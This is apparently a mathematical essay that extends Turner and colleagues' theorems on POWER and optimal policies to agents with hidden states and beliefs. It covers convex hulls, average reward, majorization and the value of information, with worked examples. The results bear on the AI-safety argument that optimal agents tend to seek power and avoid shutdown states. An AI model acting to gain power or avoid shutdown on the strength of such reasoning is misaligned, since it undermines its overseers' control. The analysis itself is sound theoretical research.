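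A small example shows that the result itself fails for hidden states, and not just the proof. A coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails. An agent that never sees it can leave it alone, turn it over or set it to tails. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step on which the coin shows heads. Leaving it alone gives even odds at every future step. Setting it to tails and then turning it over gives no heads at the next step but certain heads from then on. These plans are worth, respectively,

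γ / (2(1−γ))  and  γ² / (1−γ)

so the agent should set the coin to tails exactly when γ is above 1/2. At γ = 0.4, a heads-loving agent therefore leaves the odds even for ever. At γ = 0.9, no goal that distinguishes heads from tails makes this optimal, because tails-lovers also begin by setting the coin to tails. If the agent could see the coin, it would simply turn over the side it disliked, at any discount rate. With hidden states, a plan that is useless at one rate can be the best at another, so one has to compare attainable sets separately at each rate.

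### Better sensors and convex hulls

As stated, these theorems do not apply to a more accurate sensor, although it should be an easy case. In the two-road example, suppose one forecast is right with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.9. Turner and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, and here there are four: always take A, always take B, follow the forecast, or do the opposite.

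Following the weaker forecast puts weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 on the four final states. With the better forecast, every policy gives either two weights of 0.5 and two of 0, or two of 0.45 and two of 0.05. Relabelling the states doesn't turn any of these into the weights for the weaker forecast, so the better forecast's finite set contains no copy of the weaker one's.

Using convex hulls fixes the problem. The convex hull of a set consists of all weighted averages of its members, which an agent can obtain by choosing its policy at random. An agent that follows the better forecast with probability 7/8 and does the opposite with probability 1/8 gets weights of exactly 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The hull of the better forecast's set therefore contains the weaker forecast's entire set.

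Containment in the hull is enough to compare optimal values. An average of several numbers never exceeds the largest of them, so f · r has the same maximum over a set as over its hull. The proof for most goals therefore works unchanged if the hull of B, rather than B itself, contains a copy of A. The forecast example requires no relabelling, so the better forecast is at least as good for every goal, in line with Blackwell's theorem. The average optimal value is about 0.637 with the weaker forecast and 0.651 with the better one.

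Turner and colleagues also give conditions for a strict difference, and similar conditions can be stated with hulls. Suppose B has a vector outside the hull of the copy of A. A flat surface separates the vector from the hull, so there is a goal under which the vector has a higher value than everything in the copy. The same is true for all sufficiently similar goals. If the rewards of the hidden states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, such goals have positive probability, so the average optimal value is strictly higher for B.

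### Counting several copies

Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem uses n swaps, each of which maps A into B without changing the copies of A that the other swaps make. For optimal agents, the theorem still holds when the copies lie in the convex hull of B but not in B itself.

Aᵢ is the copy that swap φᵢ makes, and M(X; r) is the best value of goal r in the set X. If r strictly favours A, then φᵢr strictly favours B for every i, by the same argument as for a single copy. To conclude that at least n times as many goals favour B, we must also show that different swaps never produce the same goal.

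Suppose they did, so that φᵢr and φⱼr′ were the same goal q for two goals r and r′ that favour A. Then

M(Aⱼ; q) = M(A; r′)

because φⱼ turns A into Aⱼ and r′ into q. But φᵢ turns r into q and leaves Aⱼ alone, so

M(Aⱼ; q) = M(Aⱼ; r) ≤ M(B; r) < M(A; r)

This gives M(A; r′) < M(A; r). Swapping the two goals gives the opposite inequality, which is a contradiction. The argument requires the maxima to exist, but the sets can be infinite.

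For example, suppose the agent can enter one of three rooms, each with its own two roads and four final states. The room on the left has a forecast with accuracy 0.8, and the two on the right have forecasts with accuracy 0.9. The finite set for the right contains no copy of the set for the left, but its hull contains two copies. So in every orbit, at least twice as many goals strictly favour going right as going left.

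Turner and Tadepalli note that under their definition a set can contain any number of copies of itself, because every swap can be the identity. The theorem therefore holds for every n when information is free. In a finite orbit, this is possible only if no goal favours being uninformed, which agrees with the earlier result.

Hulls do not help with agents that fail to optimise. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem for such agents depends on the full list of available expected utilities, and two sets with the same hull can have very different lists. In the two-door example, if a goal gives 1 to one state and 0 to the other, a satisficer that picks at random among options worth at least 0.3 will accept the better state and all three buttons, so it goes right with probability 3/4. This holds for both goals in the orbit, although every button lies in the hull of the two options on the left and an optimal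 agent would always go left.

### Infinitely many beliefs

A noisy sensor usually gives the belief MDP infinitely many states. Each time the agent in the tiger problem listens, it multiplies or divides its odds by 17/3, and it can listen any number of times. This causes little trouble for γ below 1, because discounting makes the distant future almost irrelevant, but it becomes a problem as γ approaches 1.

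In one version of the tiger problem, the agent can open only one door and then stays behind it forever. It earns 1 per step behind the safe door and nothing behind the other door or while listening. The best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger a fixed number of times more on one side than on the other. That margin is 1 at γ = 0.9, 3 at γ = 0.99, 4 at γ = 0.999 and 5 at γ = 0.9999, and it keeps growing as γ approaches 1.

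Turner and colleagues define optimal policies at γ = 1 as a limit, relying on the fact that in a finite MDP the set of optimal policies for a goal changes only finitely many times as γ rises. Here the set changes infinitely many times as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues also prove that POWER changes at a bounded rate as γ varies up to 1. Their proof bounds the rate for each policy and then takes the largest bound, which works because there are finitely many policies. In the listening problem, the average reward per future step falls short of 1 by about 4.7(1−γ) at γ = 0.99, 6.7(1−γ) at γ = 0.999 and 8.8(1−γ) at γ = 0.9999. The multiplier on (1−γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so no bound on the rate holds all the way to 1.

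The same happens to POWER when each hidden state's reward is independent and uniform. Many goals resemble the one above, and other goals can't offset their shortfall, because no goal yields more reward per future step at a lower discount rate than in the limit. POWER still approaches a limit in this problem, but not at a bounded rate.

### Long-run average reward

At γ = 1, Turner and colleagues consider agents that maximise their long-run average reward. In the listening problem, an agent that waits for a margin of 3 before opening a door averages about 0.9945 per step, and one that waits for a margin of 5 averages about 0.9998. An agent that listens forever averages 0. Policies can average arbitrarily close to 1, but none reaches it, so no optimal policy exists.

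This problem can arise in infinite state spaces generally. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020) notes that, with countably many states, even policies that use the whole history may fail to attain the optimal average. Restricting what the agent remembers doesn't remove the problem. According to *Geometry of Policy Improvement* (2017), an agent that reacts only to its current sensor reading is guaranteed to have an optimal policy under discounting, but the guarantee needs an extra assumption under average reward.

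Turner and colleagues state their results for γ = 1 in terms of recurrent state distributions, which give the share of time a policy spends in each state in the long run. The listening agent can get arbitrarily close to spending all its time behind the safe door, but it cannot attain that distribution. One can add the missing limit points and compare the best averages the agent can approach. The permutation argument still works, because it doesn't require the agent to attain the upper limit. But the conclusion is then about how well the agent can do, and no longer about where optimal policies end up.

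This upper limit may also differ from POWER at γ = 1, which is a limit of discounted values. The two agree when there are finitely many policies, because one can take the limit for each policy and then the maximum. Exchanging the limit and the maximum needs a separate proof when there are infinitely many.

Control theorists usually approach such problems through the average cost optimality equation,

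h(b) + g = minₐ [c(b, a) + E h(b′)]

where c is the expected cost of the present step, g is the optimal average cost, and h measures how much better or worse it is to start from one belief than another. A well-behaved solution gives an optimal policy. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) explains that the standard way of proving that a solution exists makes demands that belief transitions rarely meet.

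Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, in *Average Cost Optimality of Partially Observed MDPs*, give a condition that is easier to check. With finitely many hidden states, it is

α(3 − 2δ)/2 < 1

together with some mild continuity assumptions. Here α is the largest difference, on a scale from 0 to 2, between the next-state probabilities from two hidden states under the same action. δ is the smallest overlap, between 0 and 1, of the sensor readings from two hidden states. If α is below 2/3, the condition holds for every sensor. It is easier to satisfy with a poor sensor than with a good one, because poor sensors have a larger overlap δ.

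Under this condition, an optimal policy exists and the optimal average cost is the same from every starting belief. The result is therefore of little use for comparing power, because no position gives the agent more power than another in the long run. Turner and colleagues are mainly interested in worlds where the agent can enter a state such as shutdown and never leave. Two such states give α = 2, which makes the left side of the condition 3 − 2δ. That is never below 1, so the condition rules out these worlds.

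Other approaches have similar limits. Demirci and colleagues mention a method that needs only weak continuity, but they regard its dependence on the starting condition as a limitation. *Discretized Approximations for POMDP with Average Cost* (2012) replaces the belief MDP with a finite approximation whose optimality equations always have a solution. But optimal policies for the approximation may do poorly in the original problem, and the paper's sufficient conditions for the approximate costs to converge again assume that the optimal average cost is the same from every starting belief.

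### What one can compute

Even when the values exist, it may be impossible to compute them. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Computing the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, recall a 2003 theorem by Madani, Hanks and Condon that no algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a target state in every POMDP, even to within 1/3. In a fully observed MDP, the same probability can be computed in polynomial time.

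This applies to POWER. Suppose all the probability is on a single goal that gives a reward of 1 in a target state, which the agent can never leave, and 0 elsewhere. Then POWER at γ = 1, from any belief that rules out already being in the target state, is the highest probability of reaching it. So no algorithm can approximate POWER at γ = 1 for every POMDP and every distribution over goals. We can still use a permutation argument to show that one belief has at least as much POWER as another without calculating either value. For γ below 1, an algorithm can approximate POWER as closely as we like by ignoring rewards far enough in the future, though this may take a lot of computation.

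Some classes of POMDP are easier, including those that Fijalkow and colleagues call posterior-deterministic, in which the current state, action and observation together determine the next state. The number of states the agent considers possible never grows, so once it learns its state, it never loses track of it. The tiger problem and all fully observed MDPs belong to this class. Fijalkow and colleagues give an algorithm for this class that approximates the highest probability of reaching a target to any desired accuracy, even though there are infinitely many beliefs.

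Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *Revelations*, consider a more drastic simplification that keeps only the support of the belief, the set of states with positive probability. A world with n hidden states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports, so this process is finite. But analysing it can give wrong answers in both directions, showing that an agent can achieve a goal when it can't, or that it can't when it can. In one example with two states, an agent without useful observations starts in the first state, leaves it with probability 1/2 at each step, and never returns. The agent is certain to leave eventually, but both states always keep positive probability after the first step, so the support process may wrongly imply that the agent can keep visiting the first state.

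The simplification does work for certain questions if the agent is bound to learn its exact state infinitely often, whatever actions it takes. Belly and colleagues call such POMDPs weakly revealing. One example is a machine that keeps resetting at random and shows when it resets. For these POMDPs, the support process correctly determines whether some policy is certain to visit a given set of states infinitely often, or certain to avoid it from some point on.

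Even in these worlds, computing POWER requires a belief's probabilities, not just its support. Beliefs that give probability 0.85 and 0.5 to the tiger being on the left have the same support but different expected rewards. We can use the finite process to determine whether an agent can achieve something with certainty, but not to average optimal values over goals.

### The theorems one by one

The table lists the main results of Turner and colleagues and what happens to each when there are finitely many hidden states and the agent acts on its belief. "Proved" means that their argument works once permutations act on hidden states and, where necessary, hulls replace finite sets.

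| Result for fully observed MDPs | Assumption it uses | Status for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| POWER changes at a bounded rate in γ, up to γ = 1 (Lemma 5.3) | Finitely many policies | Proved up to any fixed rate below 1; false up to 1 |
| POWER never exceeds the expected highest reward (Proposition 5.4) | No step pays more than the highest reward | Proved |
| Two states that lead to each other in one step have nearly equal POWER when γ is near 1 (Proposition 5.5) | Each move is certain | Proved for beliefs that lead to each other with certainty |
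| A state with more options has at least as much POWER for most goals (Proposition 6.6) | Free permutation of rewards; finite attainable sets | Proved |
| Keeping options open leads to at least as much POWER for most goals (Proposition 6.9, part 1) | As above; the action with fewer options never leads back to the start | Proved; if policies can use the whole history, the agent may return |
| Keeping options open is optimal for most goals (Proposition 6.9, part 2) | Other actions lead to different states | Proved if the swap leaves the other actions' visit vectors unchanged |
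| At γ = 1, more recurrent distributions mean at least as much POWER for most goals (Proposition 6.12) | Finitely many policies, so limit and maximum can change places | Plausible; proved if the limits exist and the copy condition holds at every γ close to 1 |
| Average-optimal policies tend towards larger sets of recurrent distributions (Theorem 6.13) | An optimal policy exists | Proved for the averages an agent can approach; for optimal policies, only where they exist |
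| Average-optimal policies tend not to stay in any one given state (Corollary 6.14) | The agent can reach and stay in another state | Same as for Theorem 6.13, if the agent can reach both hidden states with certainty |
| A goal's optimal policies at one discount rate are optimal for some other goal at any other rate (Proposition E.30) | Any reward at any state | False |

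## Whether a more certain belief is a more powerful one

In a belief MDP, every belief has its own average optimal value and its own POWER, so beliefs can be ranked by power just as states can. Convexity doesn't imply that more certain beliefs rank higher. It constrains only the average power over everything the agent might find out, and a particular finding can leave the agent both more certain and less powerful.

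### Certainty of a dead end

Suppose there are two hidden states, G and D. In G, the two actions lead to different final states, whose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. D is a dead end, where both actions lead to the same final state, whose reward is a third uniform draw.

The agent's choice matters only in G, so it takes the action with the higher reward there. If it gives G probability g, its average optimal value is

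(2/3)g + (1/2)(1−g)

The average optimal value is 2/3 when the agent is certain of G, 1/2 when it is certain of D and 7/12 at even odds. As in the two-road example, these figures are also the agent's POWER. An agent certain that it is in D therefore has less power than one that gives G and D even odds. Entropy does not distinguish a belief that favors G from an equally confident belief that favors D, because it depends only on how spread out the probabilities are. A belief that gives G probability 0.9 and a belief that gives D probability 0.9 both have an entropy of 0.47 bits, but the first has an average optimal value of 0.65, above the value at even odds, and the second has 0.517, below it.

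Finding out which state holds removes a full bit of uncertainty but doesn't help with any goal. The action that is better in G is optimal at every belief, so the agent never has a reason to switch actions. Its average optimal value moves to 2/3 or 1/2 with equal probability, which averages to the original 7/12.

Whether a finding is good or bad news depends on the goal. If the three rewards are all different, learning that the state is D raises the expected reward for the one third of goals that reward the dead end most, and lowers it for the other two thirds.

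The corridor of Kaelbling and colleagues shows the same thing for a single goal. The agent wants to reach square 3, and each step goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. An agent certain it is in square 1 must step east twice, and it arrives within two steps with probability 0.81. An agent that cannot tell whether it is in square 2 or square 4 can step east and then, if it has not arrived, step west, which gets it there within two steps with probability 0.905. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that an agent near a corner of the belief space tends to earn more, but this does not account for corners where the agent is certain it is in a bad state.

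### Judging a finding afterwards

In *Changes in Utility as Information*, DeGroot considers and rejects defining a finding as negative information if it lowers the agent's optimal value. An observation that makes the agent less certain indicates that its earlier belief may have been concentrated in the wrong place. Discarding the observation would not restore the higher value, which rested on that earlier belief.

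DeGroot instead compares two actions from the standpoint of the new belief. Let a₀ be the action that was optimal at the old belief b, and let U(b′, a₀) be its expected reward at the new belief b′. The value of the finding is then

I = V(b′) − U(b′, a₀)

This is never negative, because V(b′) is the expected reward of the best action at b′. The average of U(b′, a₀) over the possible findings is V(b), so I has the same average as the change in optimal value. The two can differ for a single finding. In the dead-end example, learning that the state is D lowers average optimal value by 1/12, but I is 0 for every goal because a₀ is still optimal.

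The two-road example shows how much the definitions can differ. Suppose the agent assigns s₁ probability 0.9 and hears a forecast that is right with probability 0.9. The table gives averages over goals whose four rewards are independent and uniformly distributed.

| Forecast | Probability | New belief in s₁ | Change in average optimal value | Average of I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.82 | 0.988 | +0.0137 | 0.0008 |
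| s₂ | 0.18 | 0.5 | −0.0342 | 0.0249 |
| Average of both | | 0.9 | +0.0051 | 0.0051 |

The forecast of s₁ is good news by the plain change, and the forecast of s₂ is bad news. Yet the forecast of s₂ supplies about 88% of the benefit by DeGroot's measure, although it leaves the agent completely undecided. The forecast of s₁ supplies less because an agent that hears what it expected mostly does what it would have done anyway. DeGroot similarly finds that an agent estimating a normally distributed quantity under squared error can expect to learn most when the true value is far from its first estimate.

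More informative observations scatter beliefs more widely, but a better instrument need not usually leave the agent with a more certain belief than a worse one. DeGroot gives a counterexample in which an instrument's reading is uniform between 0 and 3 in one state and between 1 and 4 in the other. A reading below 1 or above 3 identifies the state, which happens with probability 1/3, and any other reading gives no information about it. A cruder instrument, which is a garbling of the first, shows only whether the reading is above 2 and indicates the correct state with probability 2/3.

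In the two-road example, the crude instrument always moves the belief from even odds to 2/3 or 1/3, where average optimal value is 0.624. With the full reading, average optimal value is 0.617 two times in three and 0.667 the rest of the time. The mean of these is 0.633, which is higher than 0.624, as Blackwell's theorem requires. But two times in three, the agent with the full reading ends up less certain and less powerful than it would have been with the crude instrument.

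### When certainty does bring power

In the dead-end example, greater certainty can fail to bring more power because G and D offer different opportunities. If all hidden states offer the same opportunities, greater certainty does bring more power, provided we define "more certain" strictly enough.

The right definition of "more certain" is majorization. Arrange the probabilities in each of two beliefs from largest to smallest. The first belief majorizes the second if its largest probability is at least as large, the sum of its two largest is at least as large, and so on down the list. For example, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) majorizes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), because 0.7 exceeds 0.5 and 0.7 + 0.2 exceeds 0.5 + 0.3. Every belief majorizes the uniform one, and certainty of any single state majorizes every belief. *Majorization precursors to supermodularity and subadditivity on the majorization lattice* (2026)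 defines a function as Schur-convex if it never assigns a belief a lower value than it assigns to any belief that the first one majorizes. Entropy is Schur-concave, which means that its negative is Schur-convex.

Suppose that permuting the hidden states leaves the decision problem and the distribution over goals unchanged, if necessary after relabelling the actions and observations. Then average optimal value is Schur-convex in the belief.

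To prove this, write A(b) for the average optimal value at belief b, and πb for the belief that results from applying a permutation π to its probabilities. By the symmetry assumption, A(πb) = A(b). Now suppose that b majorizes c. Volodina, Sonenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Majorisation as a theory for uncertainty*, list several equivalent forms of this condition, one of which is that c is a weighted average of permuted copies of b:

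c = Σ λ_π πb

with non-negative weights λ_π that add up to one. Since A is convex,

A(c) ≤ Σ λ_π A(πb) = Σ λ_π A(b) = A(b)

If A is strictly convex, the inequality is strict unless c is itself a permuted copy of b.

The two-road example meets the condition because the four rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. The tiger problem also meets it if we exchange the doors, the sounds and the two opening actions together. With two hidden states, one belief majorizes another exactly when its larger probability is at least as large as the other's, so in both problems an agent's power depends only on how sure it is.

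The theorem also implies that if a symmetric problem starts from the uniform belief, no single finding can lower average optimal value, because every possible new belief majorizes the uniform one. A finding can still lower the optimal value for a particular goal. Suppose that under one goal, A yields 0.9 in s₁ and 0.1 in s₂, while B yields 0.8 and 0.2. At even odds the agent expects 0.5, but after learning that the state is s₂, it expects only 0.2.

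Majorization leaves many pairs of beliefs unranked. Brandsen, Geng and Gour (2021), in *What is Entropy?*, explain why with a game in which a player names w numbers and wins if the roll of a biased die is among them. One die majorizes another exactly when it gives at least as good a chance of winning for every w. Take the beliefs (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). An agent that may name one state should prefer the second, because its chance of being right is then 2/3 rather than 1/2. An agent that may name two should prefer the first, because its chance is then 1 rather than 5/6. Both games treat the states symmetrically, so symmetry is not enough to determine which belief gives more power.

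Entropy does rank the pair. The first belief has 1 bit of entropy and the second has 1.25, so the first is more certain by this measure. But with two actions and independent uniform rewards, average optimal value is 0.6167 at the first belief and 0.6175 at the second, so the belief with more entropy is slightly more powerful. Volodina and colleagues consider it appropriate that majorization doesn't rank such pairs, since one would have to specify in what way one belief is more certain than the other.

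When only some permutations preserve the problem, a weaker version of the theorem still holds, in which the weighted average can use only those permutations. Volodina and colleagues call this restricted ordering of beliefs group-majorisation. Suppose we split G into two states, G₁ and G₂, with separate rewards for each action, and keep the dead end D. Exchanging G₁ and G₂ preserves the problem, but exchanging either with D does not. A belief that gives G₁, G₂ and D probabilities of 1/2, 0 and 1/2 therefore has at least as much power as one that gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Their average optimal values are 0.583 and 0.558. Certainty of D majorizes both beliefs in the ordinary sense, but its average optimal value is only 0.5.

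Even in a fully symmetric problem, a more certain belief can have more POWER and still be worse for most goals, because the theorem concerns the average over goals, not the number of goals that benefit. Suppose there are ten hidden states and two actions. Of the twenty rewards, one is 1 and the others are different numbers between 0 and 0.01. An agent that knows it is in state 1 can expect about 1 if the large reward is available there and almost nothing otherwise. An agent with the uniform belief can always try for the large reward and get it with probability 1/10. The uniform belief is therefore better than certainty of state 1 for nine tenths of the goals in the orbit. Certainty still has the higher average, because its advantage for each of the remaining goals is about nine times its disadvantage for each of the others.

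### Average optimal value as a measure of information

In the two-road example, the average optimal value A(p) is 1/2 plus half the average gap between the two actions' expected rewards. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between the actions' rewards in s₁ and s₂. For a belief p of at least 1/2, the gap is p·|D₁ + rD₂|, where r = (1−p)/p. For a fixed number c between −1 and 1, the expected value of |D₁ + c| is 1/3 + c² − |c|³/3. Replace c with rD₂ and average over D₂. Since D₂² averages 1/6 and |D₂|³ averages 1/10, the average gap is p(1/3 + r²/6 − r³/30). Adding half of this to 1/2 gives the earlier formula for A(p).

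A signal with accuracy 0.75 moves the agent from even odds to p = 3/4 or p = 1/4. Average optimal value rises from 333/540 to 341/540, and full information would raise it to 360/540. The signal provides 8/27, or about 30%, of the gain from full information, while carrying only 0.19 bits out of a possible 1.

DeGroot observes that one can measure information with any convex function of the belief, and that choosing the function amounts to choosing a decision problem, so neither percentage is the correct amount of information in the signal. He had treated the case of finitely many states in a 1962 paper. Feldman, in *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments*, likewise starts from any non-negative, continuous and concave measure of uncertainty, and shows that each one gives its own partial ordering of experiments.

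Frankel and Kamenica call a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals the expected loss from not knowing the state in some decision problem. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it is concave in the belief and zero at certainty. In the two-road example the loss is 2/3 − A(p), which is 1/20 at even odds. Their theory also covers averages over goals, because we can treat the agent as facing one larger problem in which it chooses an action for every possible goal and earns the average of the resulting rewards. In the dead-end example this loss is zero at every belief, so by that measure even an agent at even odds has no uncertainty.

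A valid measure of the information in a single finding must satisfy three conditions. It is zero if the belief does not change, it is never negative, and its expected total over two observations does not depend on their order. The fall in entropy fails the second condition, because a finding can raise entropy. The distance that the belief moves fails the third. If an agent at even odds learns the state first, the probability of s₁ moves by 0.5 and the 75% signal then adds nothing, so the total is 0.5. If the agent gets the signal first and then learns the state, the expected total is 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625. Distance therefore cannot be the value of a finding in any decision problem.

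Frankel and Kamenica also explain why the 75% signal scores differently on different valid measures. With two hidden states, every decision problem is equivalent to a weighted collection of simple problems, each with two actions and a belief at which the agent switches between them. The curvature of the optimal value function at each belief determines the weight on that switching point. Starting from even odds, the 75% signal provides half the benefit of full information when the switching point is 1/2, and no benefit when it is above 3/4 or below 1/4. The signal therefore scores higher on measures that put more weight on switching points near 1/2.

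| Measure | Weight on switching point p, for p of at least 1/2 | Share of full information in a 75% signal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of guessing the state | All at 1/2 | 50% |
| Average optimal value, two-road example | (8p − 3)/(30p⁴) | 30% |
| Variance of the state | The same everywhere | 25% |
| Entropy | Proportional to 1/(p(1−p)) | 19% |

For average optimal value, the weight falls from 8/15 at even odds to 1/6 at certainty. For entropy, it rises without limit as p approaches 1, because entropy is based on the logarithmic score, whose penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the true state approaches zero. Frankel and Kamenica point out that no decision problem with finite utilities has entropy as its cost of uncertainty. So when rewards are bounded and the agent discounts the future, the loss in average optimal value from not knowing the state cannot be proportional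 to entropy for any distribution over goals.

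## Whether most goals would pay for information

To get information, an agent usually has to give up reward, time or options. A driver may have to pay for a forecast, wait for it, or drive to a viewpoint from which one of the roads is out of reach. Because optimal value is convex in the belief, the forecast itself has zero or positive value for every goal, but whether it is worth what the driver gives up to get it depends on the goal.

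### A forecast with a fee

Suppose a perfect forecast in the two-road example has a fee c, which is subtracted from the agent's reward whichever road it takes. The gap in each hidden state is the difference between the two roads' rewards. If the same road is better in both states, the forecast is worth nothing. Otherwise, an agent without the forecast takes the road with the higher total reward across the two states, which is the wrong road in the state with the smaller gap. That state occurs half the time, so the forecast is worth half the smaller gap. Under the example goal, the gaps are 0.7 and 0.5, so the forecast is worth 0.25.

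The better road differs between the states under half of the goals. The gap between two uniform draws exceeds x with probability (1−x)², and for the forecast to be worth more than c, both gaps must exceed 2c. The share of goals under which the agent buys is therefore

(1/2)(1−2c)⁴

At a fee of 0.04, buying the forecast raises the agent's expected reward under about 36% of goals and lowers it under the other 64%. Always buying still gains the agent 0.01 on average after the fee, because the forecast raises average optimal value by 1/20, from 37/60 to 2/3.

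Lowering the fee cannot make buying worthwhile for a majority of goals in this example, because the forecast is worth nothing under half the goals in each orbit. Among the 24 goals that assign the rewards 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 in some order, the forecast is worth 0.25 under four, 0.2 under four, 0.05 under four and nothing under the other twelve. The average is about 0.083. At a fee of 0.06, buying gains about 0.023 on average, but the agent should buy under only eight of the 24 goals.

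An agent that can decline the forecast is never worse off for being offered it, whatever its goal. The offer raises average optimal value by (1−2c)⁵/20, which is about 0.033 at a fee of c = 0.04. Access to information for a fee therefore increases power in the same way as access to free information, although under most goals the agent has no reason to buy it.

### Mean against median

The same split between average and majority occurs in the environment of Turner and colleagues where the action leading to less POWER, 2/3 instead of 3/4, is optimal for more goals. A simple layout reproduces these figures. Three places lie in a row, and the agent can enter at the first or the second. It can then stay or move forward one place at a time, but never back. From the first place it can settle in any of the three, and the best of three uniform draws averages 3/4. From the second it can settle in only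 two, and the best of two averages 2/3. The agent should enter at the first place if that is its favourite, which is true for one third of goals. For the other two thirds, it should enter at the second, because entering at the first would delay its arrival at its favourite by a step.

For a very patient agent, one step of delay loses almost no value, while exclusion from its favourite place loses some at every future step. A few large gains therefore outweigh many tiny losses in the average across goals, even though more goals lose than gain. Turner and colleagues describe this as the difference between a mean and a median, since POWER depends on mean optimal value, while the probability that an action is optimal behaves like a median. In the two-road example, the gain from a perfect forecast has a mean of 0.05 and a median of 0, so a fee between those two numbers leaves the mean gain positive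 and makes the median negative.

### Paying with options or with time

The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose there is a third road, C, with its own two random rewards, and the only viewpoint over the hills lies beyond the turning for C. An agent that drives to the viewpoint learns the state but can then take only A or B, and averages 2/3, or about 0.667. An agent that stays uninformed and keeps all three roads averages 0.675, so the viewpoint is slightly worse on average.

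However, the viewpoint is strictly better under 11/30 of goals (about 37%), while keeping road C is strictly better under only 8/30 (about 27%). The two options tie under the rest. When losing road C does hurt, though, the loss is larger.

When the agent pays with time, the result depends on how it feels about waiting. Suppose it can take a road at once or spend one step at the junction, where it learns the state before choosing. The junction has its own uniform reward w, independent of the others. If V₀ is the agent's optimal value without the forecast and V₁ its value with it, both per step, then waiting is better when

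(1−γ)w + γV₁ > V₀

Averaged over goals, the left side is 1/2 + γ/6 and the right side is 37/60, so waiting raises the average when γ is above 0.7. The agent waits under about 38% of goals when γ is close to 0 and about 43% when γ is 1/2. This share approaches 2/3 as γ approaches 1.

The final figure of two thirds overstates the appeal of information. It consists of the half of goals for which the forecast has value, plus a third of the other half. Under that last third, the agent waits only because it prefers the junction to its destination.

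Turner and colleagues say that an action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with at least as much POWER on average. The junction with its forecast has a POWER of 2/3, and each final state has a POWER of 1/2. Waiting therefore seeks more POWER than leaving immediately at every discount rate, including those at which leaving is better for most goals.

### Small amounts of information

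Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has almost no value. Buying a little information when a lot is too expensive is therefore often a mistake. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates the theorem and extends it beyond finite sets of states and signals.

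Let θ measure the amount of information, with θ = 0 meaning none, and let q(y|s, θ) be the probability of signal y in state s. At θ = 0 the agent takes the same action a₀ whatever the signal. Now raise θ slightly. If the agent's best action changes smoothly, its small adjustments have no first-order effect on its expected reward, because a₀ was already optimal. Only the change in the signal probabilities could matter:

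V′(0) = Σₛ μ(s) u(a₀, s) Σ_y q′(y|s, 0) = 0

Here μ(s) is the starting probability of state s, u(a₀, s) is the reward, and q′ is the rate at which q changes with θ. The signal probabilities in each state always add up to one, so their changes cancel and the inner sum is zero.

Both smoothness conditions can fail. An agent that is undecided between two actions may switch on the slightest evidence. Chade and Schlee also give an example in which one signal appears with probability θ in one state and never in the other, so seeing it makes the agent certain of the state, however small θ is. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition on the signals alone that guarantees zero marginal value, whatever the agent wants.

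In the two-road example, a forecast is worth nothing under the example goal until its accuracy passes 7/12 (about 58%). Its value then rises linearly to 0.25 at full accuracy. If the price is proportional to the forecast's accuracy above 1/2, the agent should therefore buy either a perfect forecast or none. Chade and Schlee list this kind of jump in demand as a consequence of the theorem.

Averaging over goals smooths out the jump but doesn't make small purchases worthwhile. A forecast with accuracy 1/2 + x raises average optimal value by about (4/15)x² when x is small. Suppose accuracy above 1/2 costs 0.1 per unit, so that a perfect forecast costs 0.05 and breaks even on average. A forecast with accuracy 0.55 then costs 0.005 but raises average optimal value by only about 0.0007.

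This conclusion depends on how the seller measures information. Near even odds, the number of bits in a forecast also grows with the square of x. The first small fraction of a bit is worth about 0.092 per bit on average, compared with 0.05 for the whole bit, so an agent that pays by the bit gets the best value from weak forecasts. Chade and Schlee caution that information may have no natural unit, in which case the question makes sense only together with a cost. They also construct a problem in which each further independent observation is worth more than the last, so counting observations doesn't settle the question either.

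### Observations that change the world

Sometimes the cost of information depends on the action that produces it. Chade and Schlee describe a firm that does not know how strongly demand responds to its price. If it charges so much that only random buyers remain, it learns nothing from its sales. It learns more at a lower price, and the cost of learning is any profit it gives up by not charging today's most profitable price. An information order can still help here, because the firm faces the same problem tomorrow whichever price it charges today.

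Comparing actions as channels cannot settle which is better for an agent when the observation changes what the agent can do next. Suppose an agent has one match left from a box kept on a shelf that may be damp. Striking the match reveals whether the shelf is dry but uses up the match. As a channel, striking it is at least as good as leaving it alone, which reveals nothing. An agent that must decide whether to store paper on the shelf should strike the match, but one that needs to light a stove tomorrow should save it.

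Blackwell's order compares ways of observing the same world when the same actions are available afterwards. Striking the match changes both the world and the available actions, so the only fair comparison is between the attainable sets with and without striking it. Neither set contains the other, and striking the match is better for some goals and worse for others, as Tarsney's result on incomplete rankings of power would suggest.

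### Planners that price observations

Planning for an observation can take a lot of computation even if making the observation doesn't reduce reward. In the tiger problem, which has three actions and two possible observations, there are about 60 million possible histories over ten steps, compared with 59,049 if the planner ignores the observations.

Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, therefore let a planner decide at each belief whether observations are worth considering. It compares the value of choosing the next action after seeing the observation with the value of choosing it from the average predicted belief. If the second value falls short by no more than a fraction κ of the first, the planner ignores the observation at that step. With rewards between −R and R, the resulting loss over d steps is at most

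κ · R/(1−γ) · (1−γᵈ)/(1−γ)

For κ = 0.01, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is at most 1 however long the problem lasts, while the highest possible value is 10.

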